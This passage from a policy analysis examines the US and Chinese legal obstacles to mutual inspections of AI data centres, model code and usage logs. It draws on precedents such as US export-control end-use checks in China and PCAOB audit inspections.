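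American companies have given thousands of Chinese employees access to AI secrets because they thought each person's work was worth the risk. This weakens the objection that no Chinese citizen can be allowed near those secrets. With an inspector, however, the company would bear most of the risk while the government received most of the benefit.

### What Washington could waive and a company could refuse

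The executive branch could remove most of the export obstacles by itself. BIS can license a particular release and attach conditions, such as who may see the code and in which room. It can also write standing exceptions, and could add AI inspections to the one that already covers nuclear safeguards and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

These rules can change quickly. In January 2026, BIS moved some exports of advanced chips to China to case-by-case review (BIS 2026). In November, it abolished the control on weights and imposed new limits on remote access (BIS 2026). According to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so the department that negotiated an inspection agreement would be well placed to get the export rules changed to fit.

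A licence for inspectors would be less vulnerable to challenge than a promise not to enforce the rules against them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the November rule, but those doubts are about extending controls, and BIS has clearer authority to grant licences. The American law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

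Some barriers are statutes that only Congress can repeal, though some include exceptions that officials can use. The energy secretary could waive the weapons laboratories' ban for an inspector, and NASA could make the certification that the Wolf Amendment requires. A separate statute protects secrets about nuclear weapons, and a president can't set it aside by executive order.

A treaty would help but would not be enough. It would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even an approved treaty does not automatically bind people inside the United States, and that a president cannot enforce such a treaty alone if it depends on further legislation. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a statute requiring companies to admit inspectors, as it did for chemical weapons inspectors.

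Without a statute requiring access, a private company could refuse inspectors. It could also admit Swiss inspectors but not Chinese ones, or let a Chinese inspector count racks but withhold the code. The government could press the company through its federal contracts, but could not order the company to admit inspectors just because the government had promised Beijing access.

A company would have fewer ways to resist an inspection if a statute required it, but it would still have some. The Constitution protects business premises from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant when a business refuses to let them in. An AI inspection law would probably need a similar procedure, which would let a company dispute which rooms and records the warrant covered. The company could also seek compensation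 for disclosed trade secrets, which the Court recognised as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The government may owe it if it discloses them after promising to keep them confidential. Training code that reached a Chinese competitor through an inspector could be worth billions of dollars, and Congress would have to decide in advance who would pay for the loss.

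## An American inspector at a Chinese data centre: Chinese law

Chinese law gives officials many grounds for keeping an American inspector out of a data centre, but most of the relevant laws allow access or disclosure if a competent authority approves it. Beijing could therefore admit American inspectors without changing much of its law. The inspectors might still not be safe, because some of these laws define secrets and spying so loosely that an official could later treat ordinary inspection work as a crime.

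### State secrets and work secrets

China adopted its State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it for the second time in February 2024. Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the old definition of a state secret, which covers a broad range of topics. These include defence, economic development, and science and technology. According to the English text in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a matter within these topics is a state secret only if an authorised body has also given it one of three levels of secrecy through a legal procedure.

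Most facts about a commercial AI cluster have probably never gone through that procedure, but a foreigner would struggle to confirm this. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires officials to publish the detailed lists of secret matters only "within the relevant scope", which in practice means to people who need them. The 2024 revision also covers data that become secret only when someone gathers or links them. An inspection agency would collect chip counts for every large cluster in China, and together these would reveal the country's total computing power, even though a single cluster's count may be an ordinary business fact.

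China's state secrets law allows foreigners to receive secrets. Under the 2010 version, an organisation that needed to share a secret with foreigners had to get approval from a central ministry or a provincial government and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipients. The 2024 version instead requires organisations to follow other state regulations when sharing secrets with foreigners. Opening a closed site to outsiders also requires official approval. Breaches can lead to disciplinary action, confiscation of any profit and prosecution. Under China's Criminal Law, obtaining state secrets for a foreign organisation, or illegally supplying them to one, normally brings five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring life imprisonment or death.

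The revised law also introduced "work secrets". These are facts that an organisation produces or obtains in carrying out its functions. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects". A draft from October 2023 was narrower, covering only facts whose leak would harm the organisation's work, national security or the public interest. The American law firm Winston & Strawn warns in *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* that the final law does not clearly define the term.

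Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the risk is smaller, because the rule applies mainly to government bodies and a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. That is probably right for a private cluster, but an inspector would also deal with officials and state-owned companies, and the rule extends to any organisation that handles state secrets. A ministry's plan for allocating computing power could easily be a work secret. The law sets no specific penalty for leaking one and leaves the details to separate rules.

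### The wider definition of espionage

The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, protects state secrets and "other documents, data, materials or items" that relate to national security and interests, but it does not define those interests. Any foreign organisation or individual, even one not working for a spy agency, can commit espionage by stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing such material. The definition also includes cyberattacks on state bodies and important infrastructure.

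An inspector who openly receives a log under an agreement does none of these things. But inspectors have to ask questions, and one who asked an engineer about a room that was not on the schedule might seem to be prying. The Counter-Espionage Law also has no procedure for licensing what it forbids, so inspectors could not get permission under it in advance and would need another rule or agreement to make their access lawful.

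Conduct that falls short of a crime can be punished with up to 15 days' detention and a fine, and foreigners can also be deported and banned from returning for ten years. Criminal espionage normally carries ten years to life in prison. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, can have foreigners refused entry if it thinks they may endanger national security. Unless a treaty limited this power, the ministry could use it to veto individual inspectors.

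### Handing over data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so a handwritten list of chips would count. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a translation from Stanford University. (China's securities law has a similar bar on foreign financial investigators.)

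Article 36 would clearly cover a request from an American export enforcement officer. It might not cover an inspector from a new treaty body, because checking that a country keeps its promises is not obviously law enforcement. Few Chinese companies would risk testing this, because a company that hands over data without approval can be fined up to 1 million yuan, about $150,000. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan, and the company can lose its business licence. The employees responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each.

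Under the same article, an inspector could get the data lawfully. The article requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under any relevant treaty, or else on the principle of equality and reciprocity. Requests made under an agreement that also sent Chinese inspectors to American sites would qualify on either basis.

The law gives extra protection to two grades of data. China's internet regulator broadly defines "important data" as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and ministries and regions draw up lists of such data. "Core data" are more sensitive and concern national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Violating the rules on core data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan and criminal charges.

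Operators of critical infrastructure must store important data and personal information on the mainland, and can send them abroad only after a security assessment. According to the translators' notes in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "abroad" in this law includes Hong Kong. Moving these records to a reading room there would therefore count as sending them abroad.

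### Critical information infrastructure

China gives special protection to "critical information infrastructure", which means networks and computer systems whose failure or leaks could gravely harm the country. The definition in DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021) names telecommunications, energy, finance and defence industries, among others, but not AI clusters. For the five years before these regulations, companies had no way of knowing who would be covered, according to DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021). Under the regulations, the ministry in charge of each sector decides which systems qualify and notifies their operators. Ministries do not have to publish these decisions, so an American inspector might have to ask whether a site was covered.

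An inspector who only looks at such a site does not break the infrastructure rules. But the rules forbid unauthorised security testing and similar activities that might endanger the system. This ban could cover plugging in a device to check what the chips are doing, as well as the permanent monitoring equipment that some researchers propose. The internet regulator, the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry in charge of the sector or the operator can authorise these activities. Illegal intrusion that is not serious enough to be a crime can be punished with up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

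Under amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for operators whose security failures have exceptionally severe consequences, such as a critical system losing its main functions. This gives operators a strong reason to keep outsiders' equipment away from their machines. The law also lets the authorities freeze the assets of people or organisations abroad that seriously damage China's cybersecurity, so an inspector accused of planting a device could face sanctions even after going home.

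### Export rules for models and code

Chinese export law has two branches. The first, the Export Control Law of 2020, covers military goods, nuclear goods, items with both civilian and military uses, and related technology. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because it covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners. Exporting without a licence can bring a fine of five to ten times the value of the transaction. If that value is small, the fine is between 500,000 and 5 million yuan. This range would probably apply to a company that showed an inspector controlled technology for free.

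The other branch is a catalogue of technologies that the commerce and science ministries keep under China's foreign trade law. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains that companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence for those on the restricted list. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, leaves the procedure for reviewing licence applications to other rules. The ministries added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

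On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's technology export catalogue. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one", 2026), counts six that would go on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list. Exporting a model's core technology would require a licence if the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or if it met a test of world leadership, which The Straits Times describes as a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. "Core technology" includes weights, source code, model design and methods of speeding up training, which together make up most of what an inspector with access to model internals would want to read.

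The threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in the abolished US control on model weights, so the two countries' export laws are moving in opposite directions on weights. The computation test would matter little under a strict treaty such as the MIRI draft, which would limit training runs to a hundredth of the threshold, though a model might still be covered because of its size or rank.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of models that are trained on core data and offered as services. It would also ban the export of certain AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) designed for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. Exporting a model trained on important data would require a licence, unless anyone could lawfully obtain the data or the amount was very small. These restrictions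 could apply even if the data never left China.

Several exceptions would help an inspector. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the draft does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so showing those to an American reveals nothing new, although the training code and data often stay private. The ministries also propose to approve licences automatically for some joint research and to exclude some model services, which might let an inspector test a model without seeing its code.

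Showing code to an inspector probably does not count as an export under the catalogue. China's technology trade regulations define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an inspector buys nothing and gains no right to use the code. The ministry already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the list is still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the events that require registration: selling the technology abroad, licensing it abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and anything else the ministry later specifies. An inspection is none of the first three, but the ministry could add it under the fourth.

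Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version is known. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the registration duty also covers exports already under way, so a company couldn't avoid it by starting a transfer early.

The commerce ministry justified the proposal partly as a way to keep AI under human control and promote its international governance, aims that could equally support an exception for inspectors. According to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), the draft appeared while Beijing and Washington were making progress in their AI talks. The timing suggests that Beijing saw no contradiction between discussing AI safety with Americans and keeping Chinese AI technology from them. In June the US Commerce Department similarly asked Anthropic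 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted.

### Enforcement against foreigners and their sources

Several foreigners and foreign companies have got into serious trouble for gathering information in China. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities said they suspected illegal business operations. That summer the city's statistics bureau fined Mintz about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval. The employees were free by March 2025. Mintz had done this sort of work in China for years, and few people would have thought of the survey rules it was fined under as security law.

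Police also detained a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas in March 2023, as he was about to return to Japan. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. The authorities have published little about what he did, so other foreigners cannot tell what to avoid doing.

The case of Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, is closer to an inspector's work. He had arranged for an American company to buy a database on China's oil industry, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison for obtaining state secrets. His defenders said that officials had classified the database only after the sale. Under the State Secrets Law, the secrecy authorities decide during an investigation whether disputed material is secret, so an accused person may not find out whether it is until after being arrested.

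Chinese sources can be punished more harshly than the foreigners they speak to. In May 2023 state television showed police raiding Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid interviews with experts for its clients, many of them foreign. The broadcast described a researcher at a state-owned company who had been sentenced to six years in prison for passing on secrets in such interviews.

None of these people had the Chinese government's permission for what they did, so the cases are weak evidence of how China would treat inspectors it had agreed to admit. They are better evidence of how unpredictable the authorities can be when permission is unclear. They also help explain why a Chinese engineer might refuse to answer an inspector's questions.

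The authorities have used similar powers over Chinese AI companies and researchers. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with technology export rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. People who work with state secrets are legally required to get approval before leaving the country, and the restrictions continue for a time after they change jobs. Beijing would have to relax such limits to staff its own inspections in America, since the people best able to read American training code are among those it least wants to travel there.

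### Counting, logs and code without a treaty

Suppose an American official visits a private training cluster in Hangzhou that does no government work and is not on the critical infrastructure list. China and the United States have no inspection agreement, and the company has invited the official on its own initiative.

None of these laws specifically forbids the company from letting the official count its racks. The chips' serial numbers would be more sensitive, because they could show the US government whether the company had obtained American chips in breach of US export controls. Chinese security officials could also argue that the rack count affected national interests, especially if the American official went on to visit other clusters.

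Usage logs would be riskier to show. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of operations and security incidents for at least six months, but those logs would not necessarily describe training runs, so the inspector would probably want the company's internal records as well. The company would be wise to seek approval under the Data Security Law before showing either to an American official. Letting the official read them on a screen would prevent copying but probably wouldn't remove the need for approval, because the law treats disclosure as a form of data handling. If the cluster also served customers, the company would have to remove their personal information.

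Showing the inspector training code would raise issues under the export rules and a further criminal law. Since 2021, anyone who steals trade secrets for foreigners or illegally provides them has faced up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. The company's consent would help protect against that charge, because the secrets are its own. But its consent would not satisfy the commerce ministry if the code counted as controlled technology, or the secrecy authorities if some of it came from a state project. A sensible company would refuse to show the code without the government's written approval.

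Chinese law is therefore stricter than American law on informal visits, but the difference would shrink once both governments had agreed to inspections. A Chinese company would also be less likely than an American one to turn away an inspector its government had approved.

### Permission and immunity

Chinese law does not rule out foreign inspectors outright. Nearly every restriction described here has an approval procedure, and even the prohibited list in the export catalogue is easy to change, since two ministries write it. Xinhua reported that the ministries removed a ban on exporting traditional Chinese building techniques in July 2025. China has also admitted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

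The legal steps would be simpler in China than in the United States. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and passes most of the laws that would apply to an inspection. It could approve an AI agreement and add the necessary exceptions to those laws at the same session. The Communist Party controls the committee, so the party leadership would effectively decide.

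An American inspector would still need permission that covers every agency involved. The internet regulator, the commerce ministry, the secrecy administration and the Ministry of State Security each have their own powers, and approval from one might not bind the others. An inspector could arrive with a valid data permit and still face questions about spying. Officials could also obstruct an inspection by classifying a record after the inspector asked for it. The State Secrets Law allows officials to be disciplined for wrongly classifying something only when the consequences are serious, and an American inspector would have no obvious way to complain. A treaty would need to list the records that inspectors may see and stop either government from withdrawing them later.

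Immunity would protect American inspectors from much of the personal danger. China's Criminal Law already requires the criminal liability of foreigners with diplomatic immunity to be resolved through diplomatic channels, and chemical weapons inspectors have similar protection by treaty. If an AI agreement gave American inspectors the same status, a Chinese court could not try them under a vague definition of espionage. China could still end the inspection by expelling them.

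The inspectors' immunity would not protect the Chinese staff. An engineer who explained a log to an American inspector would still be subject to every law described here after the inspector left, and might reasonably say as little as possible. To get useful answers, the inspectors would need Beijing to authorise the engineers in writing to speak and to promise not to prosecute them for it. Beijing could do both, but an engineer who remembered the Capvision broadcast might not trust the promise.

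The United States would also have to give Chinese inspectors whatever immunity it demanded for its own. American officials would see that protection as essential for an inspector in Hangzhou, where the law is vague and the courts answer to the Communist Party, but they would be much less happy to grant it to a Chinese inspector in California.

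## American export-control checks inside China since 2004

Since 1998 American officials have visited Chinese companies to check whether goods bought from the United States are where they should be. These visits, called end-use checks, require the Chinese government's agreement, which it has at times withheld for years. The checks show what Beijing has allowed a rival's officials to see and what it wanted in exchange.

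### What the visitor checks

BIS, the Commerce Department agency behind the deemed-export rule, also licenses sales of sensitive goods to foreign buyers. A licence often has conditions, such as requiring a Chinese factory to use an American chipmaking machine only for civilian products. BIS can check a buyer before granting the licence, to confirm that it is a genuine and reliable business, or after the goods arrive.

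To check on an item after export, a Commerce Department special agent or another American official visits the buyer's premises. *Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the department's guidelines for these checks. The official must inspect the item or the records of what happened to it, confirm that it is at the address on the licence and serves the stated purpose, and write down any evasive answers.

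An official can find a machine and see what it makes without reading the factory's designs or learning much else about the company.

### The 2004 understanding

American export-control checks in China began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the hundredth check while Norman Mineta was secretary, in 2000 or early 2001, and called it a sign of good cooperation. But China restricted the number and scope of the checks, and the two governments argued about this for years.

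In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for the visits and for discussing disputes. The U.S. government's *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a fact sheet on that month's trade talks, presented the agreement as a way to increase high-technology exports to China. Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said in a speech that October that the United States could license exports more flexibly only to countries that gave it access (reproduced in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). He told reporters that visits in China were now running on schedule and had found no misuse.

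The text of the understanding is classified. Its main terms are known from a report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). The majority wanted tighter controls on China, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. American officials must request a visit within 180 days of the goods being shipped, whereas in other countries they can usually make checks for up to five years. The visit can go ahead only if China accepts the request. The committee's staff found that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit.

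An American exporter applying for a licence to sell controlled goods worth more than $50,000 to China must first get a statement about the buyer from the Chinese ministry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *China Export Control Information*. The statement is meant partly to make later checks easier. It also means the ministry knows which companies the Americans may ask to visit.

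The rules on escorts are not public. Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, said that pandemic lockdowns had made the checks hard to arrange for "the folks from there" as well as for his own staff. His remark, in The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024), suggests that Chinese officials take part in the visits but does not describe their role.

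The delays would matter more for AI chips than for much of what BIS has checked before. A large chipmaking machine is difficult to move and reinstall, so an official who arrives three months late can still learn something from finding it in place. Servers full of AI chips fit in a truck, so a company with three months' notice could bring back chips it had lent out, show them to the official and send them away again. The House committee wanted checks within 24 hours of a request, which would leave little time for this.

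### A company's consent was not enough

In 2007 BIS tried to get access by dealing directly with Chinese companies. Under its Validated End-User programme, trusted companies could receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each sale. In return they had to keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS approved the first five companies that October.

The same month, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that Chinese organisations needed its permission to host foreign governments for export-control interviews or investigations. It also asked the Americans to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on the terms of the reviews. GAO found that BIS had launched the programme before reaching an agreement with Beijing on the reviews or finishing its procedures for carrying them out, and recommended suspending the programme until BIS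 had done both.

GAO later recorded that the dispute ended in January 2009 with another classified agreement, after which the reviews began. These were meant to go further than an ordinary check by letting officials, for instance, compare a company's customer lists with its promise to serve only civilian buyers. China was therefore willing to let Americans see some business records, but only after its ministry had negotiated the terms.

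The 2007 announcement concerned export controls and would not automatically apply to an AI inspector, but it shows why relying on voluntary access is risky. If an American AI agency signed inspection agreements with Alibaba or DeepSeek, Beijing could block them with a similar announcement.

### How many checks there have been

Even when China cooperated, the United States checked only a small share of its exports there. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* reported that five of the China licences it reviewed had required a check after delivery, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had carried out none of them. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, BIS approved 1,466 licences for exporting chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required such a check. The Commerce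 Department would not let the Government Accountability Office publish how many of these checks it had made, arguing that the figures would help smugglers.

According to more recent figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, American officials made an average of 55 checks a year from 2016 to 2021 in China, where about 4,000 licences were active. China allowed no checks from some point in 2020, which lowered the average. Without that gap it would be closer to 70, still fewer than one check for every 50 licences.

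American staffing was part of the problem. The committee's report describes the 2004 understanding as allowing one full-time export control officer in China, but elsewhere attributes the checks to two officers. Either number is small for a country of China's size. A former official told the committee's staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon export-control official quoted in the report, called the understanding "an invitation for diversion". His criticism is fair for ordinary trade, where a buyer is unlikely ever to receive a visit. Under an AI agreement, the same 55 visits a year would cover a much larger share of sites, because China has far fewer large AI clusters than import licences. That might be enough to see every large cluster at least once, if inspectors knew where they all were.

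### The stoppage and the 2022 ultimatum

By October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it treated the companies it could not visit.

The new policy used two existing lists. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. The Entity List is harsher, since selling American goods to a company on it generally requires a licence, even for goods that would not otherwise need one. Under the timetable Axelrod (2023) described to Congress, the foreign government has 60 days after BIS requests a check to make it possible. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, and may move it to the Entity List after another 60 days without a completed check. A rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued on 7 October made a host government's sustained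 refusal to cooperate a reason for listing.

That day BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reported that the additions included YMTC, a leading maker of memory chips. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

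The policy punished companies for something they could not control, because even a Chinese manufacturer willing to show an American official its machines needed its government's permission. This was unfair, but it gave Beijing a reason to allow visits, since a Chinese company would now lose its American suppliers if Beijing refused one.

China began allowing checks again within weeks. BIS head Alan Estevez said the agency removed 25 of 28 organisations from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022, in remarks reported by David Shepardson. A law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, reports 27 removals. By the end of May 2023, BIS had completed more than 90 checks in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Within a year of the new policy, BIS had completed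 more than 130 checks, over twice the earlier annual average.

Axelrod told Congress that the policy had led directly to the improvement. The end of China's Covid lockdowns may also have helped, since in 2024 he partly blamed the pandemic for the stoppage, and China lifted most of its restrictions in December 2022. But the first group of checks took place while many restrictions were still in force, which suggests that the threat was the main cause. American regulators were putting similar pressure on Beijing at the time over Chinese companies' audit records, with those companies' access to the American stock market at stake.

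The threat did not work on Russia. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reported that BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine and had much less American trade to protect than China did.

China's cooperation did not bring it general relief from American export controls. The announcement that removed the 27 organisations also added dozens of other Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Beijing still allowed checks, and Axelrod was still praising its cooperation in September 2024. The two governments could apparently maintain a narrow inspection arrangement while their wider dispute over technology grew worse.

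### Nvidia's chips and Chinese data centres

Sales of AI chips could have brought these checks into Chinese data centres, but so far the main American conditions on those sales have concerned money and testing.

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly for fear that it might contain hidden functions.

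The January 2026 rules, which opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, again required a share of the revenue. They also required the chips to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each.

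None of these reported conditions gives American officials a special right to enter the data centres where the chips would run, but they might not need one. The H200 is a controlled item sold under licence, so the 2004 understanding should already let BIS ask to see it after delivery. If Alibaba had installed 75,000 of the chips, an American official could in principle have asked to visit the cluster and count them. China could have refused, but BIS might then have listed Alibaba.

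The question has not come up in practice, because China held back from buying the newly permitted chips. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had bought none, according to Lohn's testimony. Nvidia had still delivered none by late May, when Fudan University published its analysis. Trump said China wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysis put more weight on the American terms. It argued that testing in the United States had increased Chinese fears of tampering, and that accepting the conditions could look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

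China's response makes the 2022 success less encouraging as a model for AI. Beijing admitted American officials when Chinese companies needed American goods, but it has been willing to go without American AI chips. It also has more alternatives than before. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 per cent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to the Fudan analysis. End-use checks can't cover those chips because the United States never licensed their sale, and a company that uses only them has less to fear from an American blacklist.

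An AI agreement would therefore have to offer China something other than trade, most obviously the right to inspect American clusters in return. End-use checks provide no evidence of how Chinese inspections there would work, because the known arrangements send American officials to China but no Chinese officials to the United States.

These checks make it harder to argue that China would never let American officials count chips in a commercial data centre. Like a check on a chipmaking machine, such a visit would involve a named item at a known address and the Chinese commerce ministry's approval. Reading usage logs would go somewhat further than seeing the business records that trusted companies agreed to show after 2009. Nothing in the programme comes close to examining a model's weights or training code. BIS checks what happened to goods that Americans made and sold, whereas training code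 is the Chinese company's own work.

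## American audit inspectors and Chinese companies' records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade China refused to let it see the full records of Chinese audits, partly because they might contain state secrets. China relented in 2022, and PCAOB inspectors have since read records of the kind it used to withhold, including some about large state-owned companies.

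### Why the PCAOB wanted the records

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints its members and supervises its work. Companies that sell shares to the American public must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts, and the PCAOB inspects those firms. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, which are the notes, calculations and copies of documents that the auditor relied on.

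The same requirement applies to foreign auditors, and the PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions. In August 2022, more than 280 Chinese companies were listed in the United States, and over 30 mainland audit firms had registered with the PCAOB, according to a Xinhua report in Xinmin Evening News (2022).

The inspectors examine the auditor and do not need to enter the company. But the auditor's work papers can reveal a lot that the company would not publish, such as its contracts, its main customers and where it keeps its money.

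### China's objections

Chinese officials relied on state secrets laws to limit inspections, as DLA Piper (2022) notes. Chinese law also required companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country, according to The Accountant. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted American access to audit papers on national security grounds. Under Chinese rules, Chinese officials were to do most of any on-site inspection, and foreign regulators were to rely on their results.

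The dispute was partly about sovereignty, because Beijing did not want an American body enforcing American law on Chinese soil. Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also forbids anyone there to send securities records abroad without official approval. Paul Hastings' *SEC Commissioner Paul Atkins promises increased enforcement of US listed Chinese companies* explains that the CSRC can grant exemptions. Article 177, like the Data Security Law, therefore left Beijing free to let Americans in.

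The audit firms could not satisfy both governments. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms for refusing to hand over work papers it wanted for fraud investigations. Deloitte's Chinese affiliate said its partners could go to prison if they complied. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) treats the proceedings as the start of the long stalemate. Four of the affiliates settled in 2015 for $500,000 each.

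Negotiations produced a memorandum in 2013 and a pilot inspection programme in 2016, but the PCAOB soon decided that China was not giving it enough access. In a 2021 finding, the PCAOB said that Chinese officials had repeatedly told it that access required a cooperation agreement, and had then taken positions that stopped the two sides from completing such agreements or fully carrying them out.

### The threat to remove Chinese companies

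In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The count began in 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years.

The SEC's fact sheet *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* estimated that about 200 companies based in China, worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, faced a ban. China was encouraging its companies to list at home, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) put the American stock market at 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined.

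Beijing began to make concessions well before the deadline. In April 2022 the CSRC started helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations. That month it also proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials should do most of the inspecting, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. PCAOB chair Erica Williams later said the act had given her agency the leverage it needed. The timing supports her view, since nearly 20 years of American efforts without a credible penalty had achieved little.

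### The August 2022 agreement

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. Two further agreements accompany it, one on inspections and one on investigations, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. None of the texts is public, reportedly because China asked for secrecy. The terms are known from each side's summaries, which differ in places.

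According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement, it alone decides which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without having to consult Chinese officials. The CSRC's account of the agreement mentions "thorough communications" to plan the work, and the Congressional Research Service worried that these could let China influence the PCAOB's choices.

Inspectors may see complete, unredacted work papers. A limited set of sensitive material, including personal data, is "view only" under the agreement, so inspectors can read it but not take it away as they usually would. For other material, the PCAOB can keep what it needs and pass information to the SEC. It receives the documents through the Chinese authorities, who therefore know what the Americans have asked for and could delay handing it over.

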